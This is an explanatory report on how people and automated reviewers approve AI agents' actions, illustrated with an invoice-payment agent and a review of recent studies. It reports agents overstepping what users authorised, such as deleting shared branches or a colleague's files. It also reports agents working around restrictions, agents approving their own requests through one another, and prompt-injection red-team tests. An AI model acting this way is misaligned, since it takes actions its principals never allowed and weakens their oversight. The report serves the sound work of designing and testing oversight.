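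If the merchant cannot tell whether a purchase meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase directly. This might happen with an open mandate for tickets "near the stage" if the only seats left are at the side.

AP2 tells the agent not to reuse an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so an instruction to the agent is weak protection against double spending. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2.

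The specification excludes delegation between shopping agents, so it would not cover the full chain from the invoice agent to the payment agent. It also does not specify how a company knows that the person signing may commit its money. *Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that checks people and agents against the same record of who holds what authority in the organisation. The protocol reserves the transaction amount against their limits, then issues a credential that works for one transaction.

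Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card specifications, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. The framework would give them a way to access that information.

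### How a request for approval returns to a person

Suppose the invoice agent matches an €8,000 bill from a packaging supplier to a purchase order. The agent may pay only up to €2,000 on its own, and under the intersection rule it cannot use the payment agent's higher limit. A person therefore has to approve the payment.

The agent's model outputs a request to pay €8,000. The company's application intercepts the request before it reaches the bank, compares the amount with the limit in the authority matrix, and holds the payment. Limits need to be enforced outside the model because AI agents have worked around restrictions placed on them.

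*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026), a software developer's guide, describes how OpenAI's toolkit for building agents suspends a task while a request awaits approval. The toolkit returns the held request with the task's saved state. The application can store both for hours and later continue from the same point.

Next, the application prepares the request that the approver will see. Holloran warns against relying on the model's explanation, because an attacker who has misled the agent may also have made its explanation convincing. The application should instead show the actual details and work out their effect itself. In Holloran's example, an approver can spot the error in "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" but would miss it in "I'm processing the customer's refund." For the €8,000 bill, the screen should show the supplier, the account number, the date someone added that account, the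 amount, and links to the invoice and purchase order.

The application sends the request to the finance manager, or to the substitute named in the matrix if the manager does not reply in time. Holloran adds that approvers must be entitled to take the action themselves. Otherwise a junior employee could use the agent to make a payment that the bank would refuse if they made it directly.

The application confirms the manager's identity, for example with a fingerprint, on a screen that the agent cannot operate. If the agent controlled the browser where the manager was logged in, it might be able to press the approval button itself.

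The manager's approval should cover only this payment. In Muruaga's design, the software issues a single-use approval token tied to the exact action, its details and the session. If someone changes the amount to €8,500 or replaces the account number, the payment no longer matches the token and the application refuses it. The token is much narrower than a standing permission, which approves all future actions of a stated kind.

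An approval request needs two time limits. The first is how long the request waits for an answer. Under the company's matrix, the payment stays on hold until someone approves it. The second is how long an approval remains valid. If the manager approves the bill on Monday but a fault delays the payment for two weeks, the company may by then be disputing the delivery. If the approval expired after one working day, the payment would go back to the manager.

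Before resuming, the application checks that the approver still has authority, since roles can change while a request waits. It should also check that the supplier's account hasn't changed. It then has to make sure it pays only once. If the application crashes just after the bank accepts the payment, it will restart with an approved payment and no record of the result. Holloran recommends linking each action to the unique identifier of the agent's original request and refusing to run the same action twice.

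If the manager refuses a payment, they should give the agent a short reason, such as "goods not delivered". The agent can then ask the supplier about the delivery, whereas without a reason it may submit the same payment again.

The application also logs who approved what and when. Muruaga's system writes the log entry before the action runs and blocks the action if the log is unavailable. A company should add another entry once the bank replies, because the first entry records only that the application allowed the payment.

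### Forms of approval

When the manager approves each action separately, as with the €8,000 payment, they see the exact details but can miss a pattern. Five payments to the same supplier may look suspicious together even if each one looks reasonable.

A person who approves a plan can see its overall purpose, such as paying every bill due this week, but some details may not exist yet. The company also has to decide what happens if the agent departs from the plan. In Muruaga's system, the person states the task and the permitted resources and actions at the start, and the software can either refuse anything else or allow it and flag it. The software compares only broad types of action and resource, so a payment to the wrong account could still fit a plan to pay bills. An AP2 open mandate is a more precise plan approval because it can specify the items and merchants.

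The finance manager could instead approve a batch of forty payments on Friday. Seeing them together makes it easier to notice a duplicate or an unusual account, but also easier to approve everything after reading the first few lines. The manager should be able to remove one payment without rejecting the rest. The approval should cover only that exact list, so that nobody can add another payment afterwards.

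Approval in sequence is useful when people know different things. A warehouse manager might confirm that the packaging arrived before the finance manager approves the €8,000 payment. If each takes four hours to reply, approval takes eight hours. The finance manager may also assume that the warehouse manager, who only counted boxes, checked the price.

When two people must approve a payment, they can review it at the same time, so the delay depends on the slower of them. Requiring both approvals protects the company against one careless or dishonest approver. It helps much less if both people rely on the same false information, such as a forged invoice that matches a genuine order.

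With a veto window, the delay is fixed however slowly people reply, but for the €8,000 bill the company would be relying on the manager to look at the notice in time. Veto windows are better suited to actions the company can reverse, such as a change to a supplier's phone number.

### How much review people can do

If agents take N actions a day, the application holds a share s of them, and each review takes m minutes, the daily work in hours is

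N × s × m / 60.

Suppose a large company's agents take 10,000 actions a day. If the application holds 5% of them for review, people have to review 500 requests a day. At two minutes each, that takes about 17 hours, so the company needs three people who each spend six hours a day reviewing.

The form of approval changes the total. The figures below use the same 500 requests, with invented but plausible review times.

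| Form of approval | Assumption | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | 2 minutes per request | 16.7 |
| Plan | 50 plans covering 10 requests each, 10 minutes per plan | 8.3 |
| Batch | 25 batches of 20 requests, 15 minutes per batch | 6.3 |
| Sequence | 2 minutes per reviewer, and the first refuses 5% | 32.5 |
| Two people | 2 minutes per reviewer | 33.3 |
| Veto window | 2 minutes for each request that someone examines | 0 to 16.7 |

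Batching saves time here because the reviewer spends 45 seconds on each request instead of two minutes. Some of that saving comes from opening the purchasing system only once per batch, but some may come from less careful checking. A veto window saves work only to the extent that people leave requests unexamined.

Daily totals also hide busy periods. Three people reviewing each action can clear 90 requests an hour. If half of the day's 500 requests arrive at nine in the morning, the last of those 250 waits nearly three hours.

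Rushing reviewers is risky. At 20 seconds per request, the work would take under three hours, but few people could compare an invoice, an order and an account number in that time. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permission without proper review. Holloran thinks forty vague prompts a day are enough to train people to click without reading, and each of the three reviewers in this example would get about 167.

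Refusing every action that needs approval saves review work but also stops useful work. Muruaga tested an agent on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that also contained attacks. When the controls were on and every action that needed approval was refused, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of its users' tasks than it did without the controls. With simulated approvals, the loss was 8.6 points, so approvals recovered some of the lost work, although the simulated approver took up nobody's time.

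A company can often do better by reducing requests. Holloran suggests that if every tool an agent has needs approval, the agent probably has more access than its job requires, and removing tools is a better fix than adding approval prompts. If 200 of the 500 daily requests are edits to supplier records that the agents don't need to make, removing that tool would save nearly seven hours of review a day. It would also prevent any harmful edits that a tired reviewer might have approved.

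## How well people and automated reviewers catch harmful actions

Approval prevents harm only if the approver looks at the request, understands it, has time to check it and is willing to refuse it. When a finance manager approves a forged invoice, any of these conditions may have failed, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### Evidence from before AI agents

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies assume people can do this. In Green's view, the evidence suggests that people cannot, so the policies create a false sense of security. More recently, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, described keeping a human in the loop as the answer US policymakers are quickly adopting by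 default.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment in which 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Three groups, 42 students in all, had an automated aid that named the fault, and a fourth group had no aid. While the aid was right, the students who used it ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time in the group without it. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, although the researchers had warned them to check its diagnoses. In the group without the aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly.

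Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but the students who made the mistake spent less time on each reading than those who noticed the aid's error. In a second experiment with 88 students, 11 followed a wrong diagnosis, and 5 of those 11 had checked everything. Four of the five could not correctly recall what they had just looked at. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log showing that the finance manager opened both the invoice and the purchase order is therefore weak evidence that the manager compared them.

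Researchers later pooled 18 experiments, including the first of these, in a meta-analysis. In normal operation, people tended to perform better when the automation did more of the work (the average rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation). When the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand, they tended to perform worse if it had been doing more of the work (−0.34, from nine experiments). This trade-off was sharpest where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, though few experiments tested a breakdown at that point. Taking over a job by hand differs from refusing a bad request, so the figures apply to approval only indirectly. But a manager who no longer matches any invoices may gradually get worse at noticing problems with them.

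### Looking, understanding and refusing

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with newer AI tools. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Approval screens often make approving easier than refusing in a similar way, for example when approving takes one click and refusing means typing a reason for the agent.

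People can also check carefully and still not understand what they see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a silent defect that passed the available checks, or had a defect that made them fail. Participants readily found faults when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence in front of them. A forged bill that matches a genuine purchase order is also a silent defect, since every figure on the manager's screen agrees.

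Many approval requests don't contain the information an approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some users do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

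People may also approve a request that goes beyond an assistant's task even when they understand it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the tasks it had been given. One group of 34 people decided on every action from a plain-language description and approved 40% of these oversteps. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

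Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Users who hadn't asked for the call to the airport may have welcomed it, and people are free to extend their own requests. An employee who approves actions for a company has less freedom to do so. If the invoice agent proposes a €300 service plan from a supplier, an accounts assistant might think it sensible and approve a purchase that nobody with authority wanted.

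The effect of time is less clear. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on risk, trust, time and fatigue. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier research disagrees about the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task. It also describes how to measure the bias precisely by counting the cases where a person first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the system's wrong one. This method would miss many failures of approval, because the manager usually sees the agent's proposal first and may never form a separate opinion.

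### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and an automated reviewer, which is a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a project created for the study and approved or refused commands as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

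The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
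| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116), where a second check would have been most useful. Those 116 commands may have looked less alarming to both. People might do better if the reviewer handled routine requests and they saw only a few difficult ones, but the study did not test this.

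The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue (also called prompt fatigue). However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

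The 13.6% figure is not a general measure of human attention. The testers were working on someone else's unfamiliar project and had little to lose if something went wrong. Every dangerous request was a coding command, which can be harder to interpret than a payment to an unfamiliar account. Anthropic also makes the automated reviewer and used the results to support wider use of it. The study is still good evidence that a company should measure its approvers' catch rate before relying on them.

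Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It graded 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

These sessions came from real projects, but the comparison has its own weaknesses. A model did the grading, and developers who approve actions manually may do different work from those who use the reviewer. The flagging could also distort the rates. Suppose each group had 10,000 sessions and six serious harms, all of which the safety system flagged. If it flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two methods were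 equally safe.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuse only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans it presents. The low rate for actions doesn't prove inattention, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. The higher rate for plans suggests that users read them and have opinions about them, though many of those refusals may mean that the user wanted a different approach, not that the plan was dangerous.

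Plan approval could therefore make better use of a person's attention, but people may trust a plan too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

### What an automated reviewer judges

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the agent can read files without review because reading changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project without review because the developer can inspect and reverse the edits. An automated reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

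The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. The software removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results that tools return, because attackers may have planted instructions in them. But this means that if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

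The reviewer then judges what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. An action can help with the user's goal and still be unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The reviewer should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Companies can add rules about which services to trust and which actions to block.

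Each review has up to two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and on 52 real cases where an agent overstepped and an employee had refused the action or Anthropic had flagged it afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real oversteps missed |
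|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more oversteps through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take an instruction to tidy up a code change as consent to overwrite the shared history. The full reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

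Despite these misses, Claude Code now starts with the reviewer switched on under every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval, or ends the session if the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone. Because this depends on the number of blocks, the software doesn't necessarily consult a person when the reviewer is unsure about a single action. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), by contrast, a model decides which actions need a person's approval, looking for those that are irreversible, potentially harmful or likely to affect other people, and is instructed to ask when unsure.

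If every blocked action were sent to a person, that person would see mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare, and could get used to overruling the reviewer. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, a reviewer with the March error rates would catch 83 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct.

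In another of Yan's groups, an AI model allowed 8 of the day's 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, who made the final decision. The model referred all seven oversteps, but the participants approved 46% of them. When a reviewer refers actions to a person instead of blocking them, its catch rate matters less than the person's. For the invoice agent, a payment to an account on a fraud list should fail automatically, with no button that lets a hurried manager send it anyway.

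Outside companies' tests of how Anthropic's reviewer handles deliberate attacks had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added artificial attacks to records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions could mislead Claude models into harmful actions. With the reviewer on, none of the 720 attempts on each of three models succeeded. The reviewer contributed little to this result, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with no approval checks.

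### When nobody has stated the limits

Automated reviewers do much worse when an action is harmless in itself but goes beyond what the user wanted. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents worked through 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. For each task, a reference answer listed what the agent was allowed to change.

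Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of its agent's 24 oversteps (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. There was no clear statistical evidence that they could tell oversteps from permitted actions.

These results differ so much from the 89% in Anthropic's study largely because the oversteps looked ordinary. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files linked to a range of work tickets but did not say whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. For 132 of the 143 oversteps, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a human approver who didn't know the rule would also have had to guess.

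Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as deleting only files belonging to a particular person and project. They gave the reviewers the same actions again, with and without the added sentence.

| Reviewer | Oversteps approved, limits unstated | Oversteps approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, unstated and stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% and 2% |
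| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% and 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% and 2% |

Stronger models did not remove the need for stated limits. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more oversteps with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. As a result, it wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

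Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When they repeated the tasks with the added sentences, none of the 384 runs contained an overstep, so the reviewers had none to catch.

Real instructions are unlikely to work quite this well, because the added sentences contained the same rules the researchers used to mark the answers, and few companies could write such complete rules for every task. The reviewers were also inconsistent. Without the added limits, Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 oversteps three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. A company that tests its reviewer only once on a small set of cases may therefore get a misleading result.

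If the invoice company tells its agent to "pay the outstanding bills", the reviewer has to infer which bills count. The authority matrix already settles much of this by limiting payments to matched invoices, amounts up to €2,000, and accounts at least 30 days old. Ordinary software can enforce those three limits exactly. The automated reviewer is more useful for rules that require some interpretation, such as a rule that emails to suppliers must not promise anything beyond a payment date.

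### Fewer prompts

Reducing approval requests to relieve fatigue may not make people more careful with the requests that remain. In Yan's study, participants who received 10 prompts approved 46% of oversteps, while those who received 18 approved 40%. A third group set standing rules in advance and received about 11 prompts on average. They approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about, although their rules affected which ones they saw.

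Participants in Yan's sessions spent about two minutes on the decisions, so even 18 prompts may have been too few to tire anyone. Anthropic's study is more relevant to long sessions, and the fall from 17% to 5% gives some reason to think fewer prompts would help there. But even the early rate of 17% is too low to make a fresh reviewer a reliable safeguard.

### Clearer displays

Approvers make better decisions when they can see the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 approval decisions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless unless the approver knows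 where the data came from.

Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The first showed a short description of the next action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but stated the combined effect in one place and linked it to the evidence.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
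|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organising them is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth display reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When harmful requests depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 under each display.

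Half of the requests in this study were harmful, far more than any real company should see. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 payments, of which two were harmful. Approvers who saw the short description would catch 0.9 harmful payments on average and wrongly refuse 83 good ones. Those who saw the best display would catch 1.5 and wrongly refuse 141. People who rarely see a bad payment would probably refuse fewer payments, both good and harmful. The study therefore supports showing approvers the consequences of an action, but its results can't be used to predict how many bad payments a finance manager would catch.

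A better display can also increase reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

Hossain and colleagues also used the software behind their display to block actions without asking anyone. The software tracks where data came from and compares each action with the user's instruction. In 120 simulated attacks on one agent, harmful outcomes fell from 52 to 6, while the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. For a second agent, harmful outcomes fell from 58 to 7. This works only when the software can observe every relevant step, which it often can't in real office systems. When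 the researchers hid some of the record, blocking uncertain cases cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

### Planted test cases

A company can also put harmless fake requests among the real ones to see whether approvers notice them. The evidence that such tests make people more careful comes mainly from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made another mistake at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20.4%).

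In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure gradually regained much of their trust in the aid as it gave correct answers, but they still checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the other students. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so it is unclear whether one failure would keep a finance manager alert for months. The students also saw the aid make a real error, whereas a manager who learns that the company planted the error might get better at spotting tests without getting better at spotting fraud.

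Planted cases can also measure the catch rate, which a count of refusals cannot. For example, the company could send the finance manager a fake request with a changed account number. The software must prevent any money from moving if the manager approves the request, and no real supplier should receive a message about it.

If the manager catches 40 of 50 planted cases, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. Planting 50 cases at one a week takes almost a year. Testing more often would be faster, but it would make bad requests seem more common than they are, and the manager might check more carefully than usual. The cases should also vary, because someone who has learned to look for a changed account number may still approve a duplicate bill or a payment for goods that never arrived.

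## Who may approve an agent's actions and who may change the rules

A company has to decide how to divide power over an agent, as well as find careful reviewers. A finance manager who catches every planted test case can still be the wrong person to approve a payment, because the manager may have requested it or may be able to raise the limit above which payments need approval.

### Five rights

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, distinguish nine powers over a high-risk automated action, including the powers to propose it, approve it, veto it, change the policy that governs it and keep the records. Five rights are enough for the invoice company:

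| Right | Who holds it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Grant authority to the agent | Chief financial officer, with the managing director's signature | The grant cannot exceed the chief financial officer's own authority |
| Approve an action | Finance manager, or the financial controller as substitute | Neither may approve a payment they asked for |
| Change the limits | Chief financial officer and managing director, jointly | Either may lower a limit alone |
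| Stop the agent | Anyone in the finance or IT team | Only the chief financial officer may restart it |
| Review its actions afterwards | Internal auditor | The auditor may not grant authority, approve actions or change limits |

A new grant needs the same two signatures as a change of limits. Otherwise the chief financial officer could bypass the two-signature rule by withdrawing the €2,000 grant and issuing a new one for €20,000.

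The table also corrects a weakness in the company's matrix, which had the head of internal audit co-sign changes to the limits. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces a US security control, advises that people who administer access should not also administer audits. If the head of internal audit co-signed a €20,000 limit, the auditors would later have to judge their own head's decision.

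More people should be able to stop the agent than to approve its actions, because a needless stop usually delays work by only a few hours. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) fear agents that keep giving themselves tasks and have no clear owner to switch them off. Restarting the agent needs more care, since whoever restarts it is in effect granting its authority again.

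### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person controls all of it. *CC Separation of Duties*, the Missouri Office of Administration's guidance for state agencies, explains that two or more people are much less likely to collude in wrongdoing than one person is to act alone.

Under this principle, the finance manager may not approve a payment that he or she asked for. Using an agent makes it easy to break this rule by accident. Suppose the manager tells the invoice agent to pay €3,500 for office furniture. The payment system lists the agent as the requester and the manager as the approver, so a check that compares the two names finds no conflict. The software has to trace the delegation chain back to the person who gave the instruction, then send the request to the financial controller.

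*ContextNest* (2026), a system for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on, has a similar rule. Authors cannot publish their own documents, even if they are senior reviewers. The service that changes a document's status enforces the rule, so nobody can bypass it by tampering with the user interface.

The manager may let an assistant gather the order, the delivery note and the account history, but only the company can let the assistant approve the payment, because it gave that right to the manager's post. If it does, the grant should name the assistant, set a lower limit and, as with the agent, provide a separate login. The assistant also needs to be able to refuse, which is hard if the manager requested the payment and writes the assistant's annual appraisal.

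Approvers may disagree. If the manager refuses a bill that the controller would have paid, the refusal should stand until the chief financial officer decides and records a reason. Otherwise, anyone who wants a payment can ask each approver in turn until one agrees. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, forbids an agent to get around a refusal by using another tool or agent, and the same rule should cover asking another person for approval.

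Some actions justify requiring approval from two people. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies this to operations on a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and quotes US government advice to rotate the approvers to make collusion harder. A second approver helps less against inattention than against dishonesty, since each person may assume the other has checked.

When a company has too few people to separate these duties, the Missouri guidance calls for other safeguards, such as more auditing. The owner of a three-person firm could grant, approve and set limits alone, but have an outside accountant read the bank statements each month.

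### Hidden routes and emergencies

A list of rights can leave out people who have power in practice. Wu and colleagues would check it by asking which groups could make an action happen. A group is minimal if it can cause the action and no smaller part of it can. For the €8,000 packaging bill, the minimal groups might be:

- {agent, finance manager}
- {agent, financial controller}
- {agent, chief financial officer, managing director}
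- {IT administrator}

The two directors could raise the limits until the agent could make payments without approval. The IT administrator can reset the manager's password, operate the agent and then approve the payment while logged in as the manager. Requiring a second approver would not help if the same administrator controls both logins. The company could require two administrators for such a reset and block the login from approving anything for a day afterwards.

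In a model of their own company's protocol, Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary operation needs five independently controlled parts to cooperate, but replacing a certificate opens a route that needs only three.

Emergency powers deliberately create such routes. Suppose an electricity company will cut off supply this afternoon unless it receives €12,000, and both approvers are on a flight. The invoice company could let the managing director approve one payment of up to €15,000 alone. The approval would expire that evening, the software would notify the chief financial officer and the auditor immediately, and the auditor would examine the payment within a week. The rule should never waive the check on the supplier's account.

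Dividing duties among AI agents is less dependable than dividing them among people. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing (2026) in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. To avoid relying on a model's judgement, Jing's design has one component plan an action, ordinary software check it against fixed rules, another component carry it out, and an auditor read the log.

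In Jing's benchmark of 313 cases, 98.3% of attacks succeeded when the agent acted directly, compared with 7.7% under the full design. The full design also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Removing its sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, raised the share of successful attacks to 30.8%. Jing did not test agents that collude.

Jing also told three language models to require approval before any dangerous operation. They let 78.1% of these operations through, and one treated "please execute this" as approval.

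### What an approver needs

An approver also needs knowledge, time and freedom to refuse. To judge the packaging bill, the finance manager has to know roughly what packaging costs and be able to ask the warehouse whether it arrived. The company can use planted cases to test new approvers before giving them the right to approve, and test them again each year.

A separate rule should limit how many requests the software sends the manager each day, because extra requests on a busy day reduce the time for each check. If each review takes two minutes and the manager can spare two hours a day, the limit should be no more than 60 requests. Later requests go to the controller or wait until morning.

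The manager also should not lose by refusing. A bonus for paying suppliers quickly would give the manager a reason to approve doubtful bills.

### Whether only people may approve

Automated reviewers have no shortage of time, and in some tests they catch far more dangerous actions than people do. The main objection to giving them the final decision is about accountability:

1. Whoever approves an action becomes accountable for it.
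2. Only people can be accountable.
3. Therefore no AI system may approve an action.

*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents. Its technical controls can determine whether an agent may start a type of operation, but they cannot give an automated executor final responsibility for a contract or a transfer of funds. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a reason for keeping responsibility with people and organisations: people have a stake in following rules, and can lose money or their liberty if they break them.

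Whether only people can be accountable depends on what accountability involves. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes it as a relationship in which a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to judge, can request information about an action, discuss it and impose a sanction. An automated reviewer can meet some of these demands by supplying a log and answering questions about a refusal, though its answers may not describe what actually produced the decision. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) examines whether software agents could go further by giving accounts to one another, demanding them and using the process to improve.

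Sanctions are harder to apply to an AI reviewer than to a person. *Delegation Without Living Governance* argues that the threat of punishment does not deter an AI system the way it deters a person, and recommends correction instead. A company can retrain or remove a bad AI reviewer, but this is a repair made at the company's expense, not a punishment of the reviewer. One of the 27 AI professionals interviewed for *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail".

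The premise needs one correction, because organisations can be accountable too. A court can fine a company even though the company feels no shame, so having something to lose seems to matter more than having feelings. Someone could give an automated reviewer a deposit to forfeit after each mistake, but the reviewer's owner would bear the loss because the money would belong to the owner.

The claim that approval makes the approver accountable is weaker, because "approve" can mean either letting an action go ahead or taking responsibility for it. In the first sense, the claim is false. The invoice company's software already lets a €1,800 payment through after comparing it with the limit, but nobody holds the software accountable. The chief financial officer answers for the payment without having seen it. In the second sense, an AI system cannot approve an action, but it can still decide which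 actions go ahead while a person answers for the results.

On this view, accountability lies with whoever set the automated reviewer's rules. The usual objection is that responsibility is then spread among people far removed from the decision. A chief financial officer who sets a €2,000 limit knows exactly which payments it allows. But if the rule is that emails must promise nothing beyond a payment date, nobody knows in advance how the reviewer will apply it to every email. When the reviewer makes a mistake, the model's developer, the software supplier, the IT team and the chief financial officer can each blame someone else.

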